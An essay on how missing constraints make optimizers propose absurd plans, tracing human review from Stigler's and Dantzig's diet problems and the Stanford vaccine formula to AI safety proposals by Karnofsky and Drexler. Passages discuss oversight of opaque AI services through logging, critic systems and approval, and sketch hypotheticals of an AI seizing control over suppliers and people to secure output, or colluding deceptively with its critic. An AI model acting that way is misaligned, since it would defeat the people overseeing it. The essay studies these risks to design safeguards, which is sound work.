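# Does human review of optimizer output carry over from operations research to AI?

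## Missing constraints and the people who notice them

Operations research uses mathematical models to plan activities such as shipping, factory output and staff rosters. Much of it relies on optimizers, which are procedures that search for the solution that scores best on a stated objective within stated constraints. An optimizer's specification consists of the objective, constraints and data it is given. Specifications are often incomplete because people care about limits that nobody thinks to write down. These limits are called missing constraints, and without them an optimizer can return a plan that scores best on the stated objective but would be absurd to carry out.

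Operations researchers have dealt with missing constraints since the 1940s, and the usual account is that these did little damage because someone reviewed the plan before it was used. AI safety researchers worry about the same failure in AI systems, and they disagree about whether human review will still work there. The original problem was about food, and it makes the disagreement easier to follow.

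### A small linear program

The classic optimizers solve linear programs. A linear program has decision variables, which are the unknown quantities; an objective function, which is a weighted sum of those quantities to minimize or maximize; and constraints, which are linear equations or inequalities that the quantities must satisfy. A solution that satisfies all the constraints is feasible, and a feasible solution with the best objective value is optimal.

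Shor's lecture notes *Linear Programming* (2024) start with an imaginary civilization that has only two grains and wants the cheapest adequate diet.

| | Starch | Protein | Vitamins | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | $0.60 |
| Grain 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 | $0.35 |
| Needed per day | 8 | 15 | 3 | |

If x₁ and x₂ are the kilograms of each grain eaten per day, the program is to minimize 0.6x₁ + 0.35x₂ subject to 5x₁ + 7x₂ ≥ 8 for starch, 4x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 15 for protein and 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 for vitamins, with neither quantity below zero.

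Only the protein requirement determines the optimum. Grain 1 supplies a unit of protein for 15 cents and grain 2 for 17.5 cents, so the cheapest diet is 3.75 kg of grain 1 a day and no grain 2, which costs $2.25 and also meets the other two requirements. That is more than eight pounds of grain a day, which nobody could eat, but it is the correct answer to the problem as written because the program has no constraint on how much a person can eat.

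Suppose someone notices and caps grain 1 at 2 kg. The new optimum shifts the excess to grain 2, with 2 kg of grain 1 and 3.5 kg of grain 2. The eater would now have to eat 5.5 kg in total, which is worse than before.

### Why the fault tends to show

The optimum in the two-grain problem used only one grain, and such sparse solutions are typical. Shor states the theorem behind them. If a linear program is feasible and its objective cannot improve without limit, some optimal solution is a "basic feasible solution", roughly a corner of the region defined by the constraints. According to lecture slides from Stanford, a program with m constraints has at most m variables above zero at such a corner.

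The cheapest diet never needs more foods than there are nutrient requirements. If a diet uses more, the dieter can always eat a little more of some foods and a little less of others without changing any nutrient total. If this swap changes the cost, then making it in one direction or the other saves money, so the diet was not the cheapest. If the cost stays the same, the dieter can keep swapping until one of the foods reaches zero. Repeating this brings the number of foods down to the number of requirements or lower.

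The economist George Stigler had posed a real version of the problem in 1945. The economics blog Conversable Economist recounts its history. Stigler took nine nutritional requirements and the retail prices of 77 foods and looked for the cheapest diet that would keep a person healthy. By the theorem, nine of the 77 foods are always enough. Stigler had no exact method, so he worked by elimination and arrived at $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. In the fall of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days applying the newly invented simplex method to the same data and found the true minimum, $39.69. That diet contained just five foods: wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, beef liver and dried navy beans.

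With so few foods, each has to appear in bulk. Stigler's diet included 285 pounds of dried navy beans a year, more than three quarters of a pound a day. He knew what he had left out, and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods, which Stigler wanted to keep separate from bodily need. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), a release from the professional society for operations research, describes the diet problem as poor at producing menus for people to follow literally but of great value for mixing chicken and cattle feed. Presumably this is because a feed buyer can write down nearly everything that matters, and cattle care less about variety than people do.

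Stigler's objective at least pushed quantities down, since food costs money, but an objective that rewards quantity pushes them up. If no constraint limits a rewarded variable, the program has no optimum because more is always better, and even with a loose constraint the variable can take an enormous value. A missing constraint in a linear program therefore often shows up as a ridiculous number beside one item on a list, which people can spot without using any mathematics.

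### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig, who devised the simplex method, found this out when he used a linear program to plan his own diet. He told the story in a 1990 essay, *The Diet Problem*, which Conversable Economist quotes at length. In the early 1950s he had moved to the RAND Corporation in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He expanded the list of foods to over 500 and limited the diet to under 1,500 calories a day. He wasn't concerned with cost. He thought the trouble with diets was hunger, so he set out to maximize the feeling of being full. After much thought, he measured fullness as the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it. A colleague, Ray Fulkerson, was skeptical because people in their line of work solved models for others to follow.

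The objective in effect rewarded dry matter, so under a calorie ceiling the foods that scored highest were those with the most dry matter per calorie.

The first menu was odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig looked for a mistake and found that his data source described vinegar as a very weak acid with zero water content, so the program counted its entire weight toward fullness. Some constraint, most likely the calorie ceiling, must have stopped it at 500 gallons. He decided vinegar was not a food and ran the program again.

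The second menu looked plausible except for 200 bouillon cubes a day. The next morning Dantzig dropped four cubes into a cup of hot water and had to spit it out because it was brine. He phoned his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that none was necessary because most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day, and by his account that was how upper bounds on variables came into linear programming.

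The third menu contained two pounds of bran a day. His wife, Anne, doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls. With that limit in the model, the fourth menu was almost the same as the third, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran. Anne had had enough. She put him on a diet of her own, using the ideas she liked from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

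The vinegar and bouillon mishaps had different causes. The vinegar came from a data error that anyone checking the data line by line could have caught. Vinegar is nearly all water, so with the right figure in the table its score would have dropped to almost nothing. The bouillon came from a missing constraint, which the same check would not have found because there was no line to check. Every figure for bouillon may well have been correct. As the doctor's answer showed, the constraint was missing because the people who drew up the requirements were writing for readers who already knew about salt.

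Each repair also dealt with only one food and left the objective unchanged, so the optimum shifted to the next food that had plenty of dry matter and no cap. The limit on bouillon cubes, for example, did not cover the other salty foods, as a limit on salt itself would have. With some 500 foods in the data, fixing them one at a time could have taken a long while. The Dantzigs never finished the model. They ended with an override, meaning that a person replaced the optimizer's output with her own decision.

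### Three safeguards

Dantzig wrote this account nearly forty years later and told it for comic effect, so its details are weak evidence. The story is useful because it contains three quite different checks, and each caught something.

Dantzig found the zero by reading the model. He could start from an absurd quantity, look up the coefficient that produced it and see that the coefficient was wrong. This works only if a person can read the model's objective and constraints and trace them to the solution. Linear programs are unusually good in this respect because each constraint has a "dual value", the rate at which the objective would change if someone loosened that constraint slightly. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization, works through a diet of corn, milk and bread with at most ten servings of each. The cheapest menu has ten servings of milk, ten of bread and about two of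 corn, for $3.15. The dual values show that loosening the cap on bread would save about 11 cents a serving, loosening the cap on milk about 7 cents, and loosening the cap on corn nothing. A reader can see from these values that the caps on milk and bread are keeping the menu from being cheaper. But dual values cover only constraints that are in the model, so Dantzig could not have used them to discover that a limit on salt was missing.

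In review, a person examines an optimizer's output before anyone uses it. Anne Dantzig did this over the telephone. She could do it without understanding the model because she knew things the specification lacked, such as what a supper looks like and what eating two pounds of bran would do to a man. Her review worked best on items that stood out. She laughed at the vinegar but let the rest of that first menu pass as a bit weird.

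A trial run is limited use of a solution, in simulation or on a small scale, before full use. Dantzig tried four of the 200 bouillon cubes in the daily dose, or 2 percent, and got a mouthful of brine. Anne's review, a pun about cornering the bullion market, had already marked the number as silly, but Dantzig learned that salt was the problem only when he tasted the cubes, and he then consulted the doctor.

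Conditions were easy in this case because the author understood the model, the reviewer knew the subject, and a day passed between menus. It is harder to establish how often working analysts had these advantages and used them.

A program with a missing constraint is still valid and runs without an error, so the software does not flag the omission. Recent work on language models that turn written descriptions into optimization models illustrates the problem. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) reports that missing constraints account for 37.3 percent of errors on one set of test problems and 20.0 percent on another, and that existing systems start debugging only when the code fails to execute. *SemOPT* (2026) examined the 40 problems its own system still got wrong after correction. Of those errors, 28 were in the mathematical model, and constraints were the largest single source of these 28, which the paper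 attributes to constraints carrying a problem's implicit requirements. *OptArgus* (2026) catalogues such errors, and its category for missing implicit constraints includes default business rules, which everyone in the firm knows.

### The general claim, and a qualification

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) stated the problem in a form that covers AI. He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

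Dantzig's salt fits the description well. Salt intake appeared in neither the objective nor the constraints, but it went to an extreme because it was tied to something the objective rewarded, as salt is dry matter without calories. The "often" in Russell's statement is therefore an important qualification, since there is no particular reason to expect a quantity without such a tie to go to an extreme.

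Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved one version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the optimizer's objective, or proxy, includes only some of them. The proxy always rises when an included attribute rises. They showed that if the optimization settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This happens because any resources used for an omitted attribute could go to an included one instead.

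An objective that includes everything people care about can still fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on this framework and considers an agent trained to care about all the attributes that people care about. It shows that, under some conditions, a proxy can exist whose highest-scoring outcome is catastrophic by human standards. The result does not establish how common such proxies are. Dantzig's vinegar is a simple example of the same problem, since his objective included vinegar but gave it the wrong weight.

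The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that Russell's conclusion does not follow automatically. It is plausible when the optimizer pushes some variable to a value that never occurs in ordinary life, but much less so when an ordinary value is enough. His example is an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient methods 15, innovative ones 30, and domination of the world's widget industry 10,000. An AI that maximizes widgets has a reason to dominate the industry, while one with a target of 15 can apparently run an efficient factory and leave the rest of the world alone. Likewise, if Dantzig had asked for any menu of ordinary bulk, many ordinary suppers would have qualified.

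Armstrong then takes back part of the concession. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, so that the best possible score is zero at exactly 15. In a world with accidents, v varies, and the expected score works out as

−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²

where E(v) is the average output and var(v) is its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuates. Running the factory sensibly takes care of the second term. The first term still improves whenever fluctuation falls, and driving fluctuation down to almost nothing is itself an extreme aim. It could justify excess capacity, control over suppliers and, in the limit, control over anyone who might interrupt production. A modest target thus weakens the pressure toward extremes without removing it, and it may also make the extreme harder to see. Fifteen widgets looks fine on a printout, whereas 500 gallons of vinegar does not.

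### Bounded AI services

One way to keep an optimizer away from extremes is to give it a small task. The idea owes much to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services. In an earlier talk, published by EA Global as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler described AI systems as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". A bounded AI service is an AI system built for one kind of task, with limits on its time, resources and scope. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the text, however much history or chemistry it had to know to do it well. The service's specification is its task description together with the rule that scores its results.

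That definition doesn't require anyone to be able to read the system's workings, and in practice nobody can. A large neural network is an opaque model, meaning that people can't tell from its parts why it produced a given output. It can produce far more outputs than any person could survey, and users or other software often act on an output within seconds. Anne Dantzig had one menu a day to consider, from a model that her husband had built and could take apart. The question is whether the protection she gave him is still possible without those conditions, and whether keeping the task small preserves enough of it.

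## How reliable review was in operations research

If absurd plans often got past review in operations research, contrary to the usual account, then less protection can carry over to AI than either side supposes. Testing that account requires comparing what the profession told its analysts to do with what they did.

### What the profession prescribed

Operations researchers distinguish verification, which is checking that the program does what its designer intended, from validation, which is checking how well the model's outputs agree with reality. In their encyclopedia entry *Validation*, Gass and Harris (2001) name two main aspects of validation. For face validity, people examine the assumptions and data for logical consistency, and experts who know the real situation review the results. For predictive validity, the analyst tests the model's predictions on events not used to build it.

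Analysts can also compare a model with current practice. They enter the plan that an organization already follows, check whether the model's costs and quantities match the organization's records, and then ask why the model's optimal plan differs from the current one.

These checks differ in how well they expose a missing constraint. Verification has almost no power to do so, because the program still does what its designer intended. Predictive tests are weaker than they look, because past data come from people who obeyed the unwritten limit. A model of household food spending could predict grocery bills for years without any limit on salt, because no household in the data lives on bouillon. An optimizer may then pick a plan far outside the data, where nobody has tested the predictions. *Validation Issues* (Marcuse, Pilati and Sparrow, 1979), a paper on energy models, similarly warns that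 a model can simulate the past well and still mask or exaggerate the effects of a new policy.

Comparing the optimum with current practice works better. A wide gap between the two means either that current practice is wasteful or that the model lacks something, and someone who knows the work can often tell which. That person is judging face validity, so for missing constraints the doctrine ultimately relies on the kind of review that Anne Dantzig gave over the telephone.

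In *Decision-Aiding Models*, Saul Gass (1983) reviewed the difficulties analysts had in applying methods from operational and technological problems to public policy. He stressed the analyst's role in giving users enough information to decide whether and how to use a model, including its validation, its documentation and the confidence it deserves. Marcuse and colleagues went further and wanted users to take part throughout, with frequent reviews during the model's development, though they admitted that this was asking a lot of decision makers.

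### What the surveys found

In April 1977 the US National Bureau of Standards held a workshop on how the government could get more use out of its large models. In 1979 the bureau published the proceedings, *Utility and Use of Large-Scale Mathematical Models*, edited by Gass. Two speakers had survey data.

One was Garry Brewer, who with Martin Shubik had surveyed the models, simulations and war games in the Defense Department's active inventory around 1971. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, administered their questionnaire, which ran to some 70 pages but still had a response rate above 90 percent. Brewer told the workshop that over half of the models had never been reviewed by anyone outside the group that built and used them, which he called scandalous. He and Shubik also concluded that usually no one person was responsible for a model over its life,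 and that hardly anybody evaluated how people used the models.

Brewer also cited Paul Bracken and others at the Hudson Institute, who had recently pointed out that many models of land war in northern and central Europe left out cities. Everyone who worked with those models knew that Europe has cities. Like the limit on salt, the fact was perhaps too familiar to write down, and no reviewer added it before the models went into use. Brewer did not name a decision that went wrong as a result, so it is unknown what harm, if any, the omission did.

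His figure covers only outside review. The people who built and used these models presumably looked at the output often, and an insider's review can be good. The sample also included simulations and war games, which don't search for a best plan, so the figure doesn't describe optimizers alone.

Gary Fromm's team surveyed civilian agencies, identified over 650 models, and got detailed information from more than 230 project directors. The median model had 25 equations, and about a quarter had fewer than ten, so a patient person could in principle have read many of them. But in about 75 percent of cases, the documentation was too poor for anyone outside the project to set up and run the model. Many of the models may therefore have been readable only to the people who wrote them, who were badly placed to notice what they had left out. When asked about standards for reviewing models, respondents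 conceded that standards would make models more credible, but they were mostly against them because they feared red tape and stifled innovation.

Surveys like these count reviews but don't describe them. Marcuse and colleagues described some of their own reviews of a linear program of the US steel industry, which they used to look for promising energy-saving technologies. An inventor had proposed a combined blast furnace and coal gasifier, and the process looked extremely attractive when the model used his cost and performance figures. The steel industry replied that the process would not work as advertised. The model's sponsor sided with the industry, and the team added a constraint to keep the process out of the solution.

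This is close to what the doctrine requires. The optimizer had favored a process based on an enthusiast's data, and people who knew the industry objected. But nobody had built a pilot plant, so nobody knew whether the objection was right. We can't tell from a record of the override alone whether the reviewers caught an error or rejected a good idea.

The team also ran the model on the conditions of 1973 to 1976. The total energy use it calculated came within 10 percent of the actual figure, but the energy needed per ton of steel moved in the wrong direction as production changed. Actual energy per ton rises as output falls, because a steelmaker has to keep a blast furnace hot even when orders are slack. The linear program could not represent that fixed requirement. The team decided that the fault did not matter for its long-run questions, which seems reasonable, but a reviewer who looked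 only at the total would have seen nothing wrong. Marcuse and colleagues left some other discrepancies unresolved for lack of resources, and they expected other teams, nearly all of them short of money, to skimp on validation.

Practice seems to have continued to lag behind the textbooks. Hoad, Monks and O'Brien interviewed eight simulation practitioners. Their study started from earlier evidence of a substantial gap between the theory of experimenting with a model and what practitioners did.

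### Fifty-four "wrong" models

*Are "wrong" models useful?* (Tsioptsias, Tako and Robinson, 2022) is a much more recent paper and the most detailed study of faulty models in ordinary commercial work. It is based on interviews with 22 modelers from six private companies. The modelers all built discrete event simulations, which imitate a system such as a clinic or a production line as a sequence of arrivals, waits and completions. The interviewers asked about projects that had not gone well and collected 54 stories. They counted a model as "wrong" if the modeler or the client thought it was.

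Clients seem to have objected when results looked strange, but not to have asked how plausible results were checked. In 27 stories the problem lay in the model's results, and clients and modelers raised this kind of problem equally often. Typically the numbers or the animation did not match what the client knew or expected, so clients were in effect doing face validation. Some of these stories involve results that clients were wrong to doubt. In eight other stories the model had never been properly validated or had failed validation, and only modelers raised this problem.

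The published results group the faults by who raised them, not when, so the best clue to timing is what happened to each model afterwards. Clients used, or meant to use, 25 of the 54 models despite the faults, and 17 of those 25 were used in decisions. Clients did not use another 24 as they stood. According to the same interviews, modelers repaired 18 of these and clients then used them, while the other six went unused. What happened to the remaining five models is unclear.

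The 18 repairs are good evidence for review, since in those cases somebody found the fault in time to fix it. The 25 are harder to interpret. In seven of them the client had no alternative, and in another seven the client was happy with the model anyway. A rough model can be good enough for a rough decision, and Tsioptsias and colleagues argue that many of these were. But some of the models that clients still used had missing or wrong logic. In nearly half of these projects, noticing a fault did not stop the client from using the model.

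These numbers don't give a catch rate, because somebody had called each of the 54 models wrong, so the sample couldn't include a fault that nobody noticed. Many of the complaints were about office politics or changes of scope and had little to do with absurd output. A simulation also doesn't search for the best plan, so it isn't driven toward its own faults as an optimizer is. That probably makes absurd results rarer in simulation and the remaining faults less conspicuous.

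### Why anecdotes cannot give a rate

The same difficulty affects nearly everything operations researchers have written about their errors. Tsioptsias and colleagues point out that papers in the field usually present successful models and seldom mention failed ones. The failures that do get published tend to be like Dantzig's diet, which someone caught before it did any harm.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose reviewers catch a share p of all absurd plans. People go on to tell the story of a caught error with probability a, and of an uncaught error with probability b. Among the stories that get told, the share in which somebody caught the error is

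pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

As an invented example, suppose reviewers catch half of all errors, and people tell stories about one in ten of the caught errors but only one in a hundred of the uncaught ones. Then 91 percent of the stories would be about caught errors. The percentage would be the same if reviewers caught 91 percent of errors and people told both kinds of story equally often. We therefore can't tell from the stories alone whether a profession catches nine errors in ten or only half.

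There is good reason to think that a is larger than b. An analyst who stopped a silly plan can tell an amusing story in which nobody was harmed, while a firm that carried one out has a reason to keep quiet and may never have traced its losses to the model. Newspapers have the opposite bias, because they report failures that hurt people. News cases can therefore show how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

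### A readable rule at Stanford

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine received its first Covid-19 vaccines and used a formula to decide which staff should get them first. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, explain that the formula used no machine learning and followed rules that people had written. Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, told Marketplace that it was not that complex. According to a schematic that Hao's magazine obtained, its inputs included age, with points for being under 25 or over 65, the type of job, and how common Covid-19 was in that job and department (BigDATAwire, 2020). Giving the doses to the highest scorers is a very simple optimization, since it maximizes the total score of the people vaccinated with the available supply.

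Stanford assigned just seven of its first 5,000 Covid-19 vaccine doses to its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, most of them doctors still in training, according to NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). Many of them regularly treated Covid-19 patients, while some of the senior doctors on the vaccination list had been working from home since March. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) describes an email in which a chief resident passed on the explanation that residents scored low because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation.

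This went against Stanford's intentions. In its *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit*, Stanford Health Care promised to focus first on staff caring for patients in higher-acuity settings, which treat the sickest people. California's public health department (CDPH, 2020) told facilities to consider a worker's exposure on the job first and age second.

The media kit also lists a workforce of more than 35,000. A lottery for 5,000 doses among 35,000 people would have reached about 185 residents, or about 93 if the hospital had set aside half the doses for second injections. The formula did far worse than chance for a group that the policy should have favored. Anyone who counted the names by job would have seen this at once, but it was much harder to see from the list itself because the error lay in who was missing. Everyone on the list worked for the hospital and had some claim to a vaccine, and no single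 entry was as obviously wrong as 500 gallons of vinegar.

People did review the list. A neurology resident who helped organize a protest told NPR that they had done so multiple times, and that no department chair or chief resident had taken part in the decision. The chief residents wrote to the leadership that, as they understood it, someone had identified the error on Tuesday and the hospital had decided not to revise the plan before releasing it on Thursday. Both accounts come from people who objected to the plan. In their apology, the leaders said they had not anticipated the outcome but should have acted more swiftly to address the errors. If the chief residents were right, review caught the error two days before the release, and the hospital released the plan without fixing it.

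Being able to read the formula may even have done some harm. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist and AI researcher at Harvard, suggested to Ross and Brodwin that the developers may have expected it to work because they understood every factor in it. He thought a simple trial run would have exposed the problem. The hospital could have emailed the tool to its staff, asked them to enter their job, age and level of training, and checked who ranked highest.

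The correction came from the people the plan had passed over. Over 200 residents and fellows protested on Friday, December 18, the day vaccinations began. Mary Hawn, the chair of surgery, asked her staff who had a place in the first wave to bring a resident who saw patients and give that resident their dose. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reported that Stanford replaced the formula within a week with a method that put more weight on exposure in clinical settings.

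### Small projects and clients who could refuse

A defender of the historical claim can fairly object that much of this evidence comes from defense models and a pandemic vaccine rollout, which differ greatly from the shipping schedules and staff rosters that made up much of operations research. There, an analyst might spend weeks on one problem and produce one plan, or a handful, for a client who usually knew the operation well and had to live with the result. A depot manager who receives an impossible delivery route will generally say so before a truck leaves. Journals and government surveys would rarely record such episodes, so the evidence may well understate how often review worked.

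The defender can also point out that nothing changed until the client consented, and clients often didn't. *A Survey of Management Science Implementation Problems* cites an estimate that only about 40 percent of management science projects are fully implemented. At the National Bureau of Standards workshop, Fromm estimated that between one third and two thirds of civilian models never achieved their intended direct use in policy. Even if clients had refused plans at random, a 40 percent rate would have kept about 60 percent of the absurd ones from full use. Presumably clients refused absurd plans more often than sensible ones, so the share kept from full use was higher.

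This strongly defends the outcome but only weakly defends the reviewers. Fromm thought models were little used probably mainly because the people who built them were too distant from the people who made policy, with missing data as another serious obstacle. He did not suggest that policy makers were spotting errors. Refusing plans because of distance or missing data blocks bad plans, but it also loses the benefits of good ones. It also works as a safeguard only if inaction is the default, so that a plan nobody has time to examine is not carried out.

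Reviewers in operations research caught some absurd plans. In small projects with a knowledgeable client who had to agree first, they may well have caught most of them, though nobody seems to have measured the share. The missing cities and the Stanford formula show that a readable model did not always make review reliable. Where review did work, slow projects, short lists of options and a client's power to do nothing usually helped, and the historical evidence doesn't let us separate their effects from the reviewer's.

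## The case that review carries over to bounded AI services

Review in operations research worked best when plans arrived slowly, as proposals, and the reviewer could reject them. People who expect review to carry over to AI want to design AI products to meet those conditions. They mostly concede that nobody will be able to read the models, but they think a person can still catch an absurd result if the system has a small task and only proposes what to do.

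### Tools that display their answers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this case in 2012. He argued that the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool, in the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

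Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool using two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action. The tool instead reports it, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, and so leave the execution out. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its top answers with a score for each. He expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected to drawing conclusions about AGI from Google Maps.

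By this definition Dantzig's diet program was a tool, because it printed a menu and he was free to ignore the vinegar. But it was still an optimizer with an incomplete P, and Karnofsky accepted that a tool could misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. He saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery, because disguising the scores would serve no purpose in a program that only displays them. The person reading the display therefore has to catch any missing constraint. One reader replied with a joke in which a program works out how to bring about peace on earth and invites the user to press Enter, and two years later only crickets are left.

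Karnofsky also answered the common objection that a tool must gather data, which is itself an action. He replied that a tool could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. Another common objection was that AGI would come from a program that rewrote its own code and became an agent along the way. He thought such a process could stop after a set number of rewrites and yield another tool.

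He had less to say against the objection that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Anyone that reckless, he argued, would ignore safety theory too, so stopping them would take security measures. Even if he was right, that gives no reason to think ordinary companies will stick to tools. As another reader pointed out, customers buy autopilots and trading programs because they act faster than people can.

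### Drexler's premises

Karnofsky's safeguard comes at the very end, when the system has its answer and a person decides what to do with it. Drexler looked for protection earlier, in the choice of task and the way people build the system. The parts of his 2019 report that bear on review fit together as an argument with six premises:

1. People can divide most useful work into tasks with a bounded purpose, a deadline and a budget. (Task)
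2. Complex work such as engineering design has natural stopping points where a person can choose how to go on. (Task)
3. Strong optimization for a bounded task strips a system of abilities it doesn't need. (System)
4. People can control an opaque system through what they let in and what they let out. (System)
5. Developers test their systems, learn from how they perform in use, and can have other AI systems criticize them. (Institution)
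6. Competition doesn't force organizations to give up oversight of their most important decisions. (Institution)

If these all hold, a person can stop an absurd proposal before it does much harm, without being able to read the model that produced it.

### What a bounded task does to a system

Drexler argues that stronger optimization can make an AI system less dangerous when its task is bounded, although AI safety researchers had often assumed the reverse. A competitive race car can't carry a load of passengers, because anything that helped it do so would slow it down. Similarly, abilities that an AI system doesn't need for its task use computing power and training time, so a developer who takes this into account should end up with a system that lacks those abilities.

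This depends on how the developer writes the score. The objective has to be bounded in space, time and scope, and the score has to charge for resources and for side effects that people care about. In symbols, the optimizer looks for the candidate x that maximizes

V(x) − aR(x) − bS(x)

where V(x) is the value of x for the task, R(x) is the resources it uses, S(x) is its side effects, and a and b are prices that the developer sets. The prices needn't match real costs. A developer can make computation artificially expensive so that the system has little capacity left for elaborate plans, including plans that work through some surprising side effect.

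With a bounded objective, the system gains nothing from distant or long-term effects. The penalty for side effects also steers the optimizer away from them. But someone has to decide what belongs in S(x), and leaving out a side effect has the same effect as leaving out a constraint. Drexler hopes to fill much of this gap with models trained on large collections of human opinion to predict what people would approve of.

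Limiting an AI service to a small task also doesn't prevent absurd proposals within that task. Dantzig's program was about as bounded as software can be, with no abilities beyond its task and no way to act on the world, and it still recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. Keeping the task small does limit how far a mistake can spread, which gives a reviewer more time.

### Control without a readable model

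Drexler expects neural networks to remain opaque, but he argues that people can still know a good deal about what they can do. A system's outputs can contain only information from its training and inputs, plus what it can infer from them. Inference has limits, since nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from physics alone. The same holds for groups of components, because a component can't pass on information it never had, whatever code the components use to communicate.

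Developers can make some of the internal activity visible too. If they train a system with access to an efficient outside resource, such as a separate physics simulator, there is little pressure for the system to develop the same ability internally, and they can log every use of the simulator. They can train a second network to test whether the first contains a particular kind of information. They can also log which services a system calls. A food production planner would normally call services for cooking and delivery, but a call to one for synthesizing neurotoxins should alert someone.

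All of this works best against a system that strays outside its task. It would have done little to stop Dantzig's program from recommending 200 bouillon cubes, because the program needed no unusual information or resources to do so. For mistakes like that, Drexler's argument depends on criticism and human choice.

### Criticism and choice

AI's biggest advantage over a linear program may be that a model trained on a vast amount of text is likely to have picked up the common knowledge that Dantzig's program lacked, such as the fact that people can eat only so much salt. Drexler proposes using models of human concern so that a design service takes important considerations into account and drops options with predictable harms. When such a model predicts that people would be concerned but can't predict whether they would approve, the service can ask them. A separate AI system can act as a critic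 of each proposal. Drexler thinks deceptive cooperation between the critic and the design service would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

He also notes that predicting whether people would approve of a result is different from predicting the result. An approval model can flag a perverse plan when the planner has predicted the plan's effects, but it can still miss harm that no part of the system predicted.

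Drexler's main example of complex work is engineering design. In the service he sketches, one component discusses the client's wishes in ordinary language and another turns them into a technical specification. The core then generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, much as AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, does with computer programs. Further screening compares the surviving designs before anyone builds one. A person can step in between these stages, and Drexler counts this as part of the service's value, because clients often learn what they want by looking at options. (He deals separately with the danger of optimizing advice to win acceptance.)

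The weak point is the step from ordinary language to a technical specification, where constraints go missing. Language models tested on writing optimization models still leave constraints out. Evidently, a language model can have learned a fact and still fail to apply it when it matters.

### Speed and rivals

Even if oversight works, organizations might drop it to keep up with faster competitors. Drexler first considers basic AI research, where the pressure for speed could be intense. Having people participate in each step may slow the research, but they can set its goals, judge its results or watch for danger from outside without delaying it, because a new algorithm or training method has no direct effect on the world until someone applies it. He excludes applications from this part of the argument, so it offers little direct help to a hospital or a bank.

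For decisions in the world, he concedes that competition will favor AI control where speed is critical, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He expects people to keep strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. The United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the plans provide for almost immediate strikes. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader with little time could scan them and choose by instinct.

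Letting the leader choose from a menu of options would preserve the leader's authority, but it's hardly a review, since it relies on every option being sound. Much of what organizations want to automate also falls between missile guidance and nuclear strategy, where the effect of competition is less clear.

### A hospital roster

Suppose a hospital buys an AI service that proposes four-week rosters for nurses. One ward has 5 senior nurses paid $50 an hour and 10 junior nurses paid $35. Each nurse works twelve 12-hour shifts per roster, at most nine of them at night, and night work pays 30 percent extra. Every day and night shift needs at least three nurses. The service looks for the cheapest roster, but nobody has told it that a senior nurse should be present every night.

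Basic pay is the same whatever the roster, so only the night premium affects which roster is cheapest. The premium is $180 a night for a senior nurse and $126 for a junior one, so each night shift moved from a senior to a junior saves $54. There are 84 night places to fill, and the juniors can fill up to 90, so the cheapest roster has no seniors at night. It costs 28 × $54 = $1,512 less than a roster with one senior every night. Like Stanford's vaccine list, this roster is faulty because it leaves out people who should be on it.

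| Stage | Safeguard | Effect on this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and access | The service can't book agency staff or change payroll | None, but the damage stays within the roster |
| Scoring | A $30 charge for each shift assignment that differs from the last roster | Keeps seniors on nights if they were there before |
| Criticism | A second AI system compares the proposal with past rosters | Probably lists the 28 nights without a senior |
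| Choice | The head nurse sees several rosters and their costs | Shows her the price of having a senior every night |
| Trial run | One ward simulates the roster against last month's emergencies | Exposes the fault if an emergency needed a senior |
| Approval | The old roster stays in force until she signs | Gives her time to object |
| Use | Nurses report problems to the developer | Improves later rosters |

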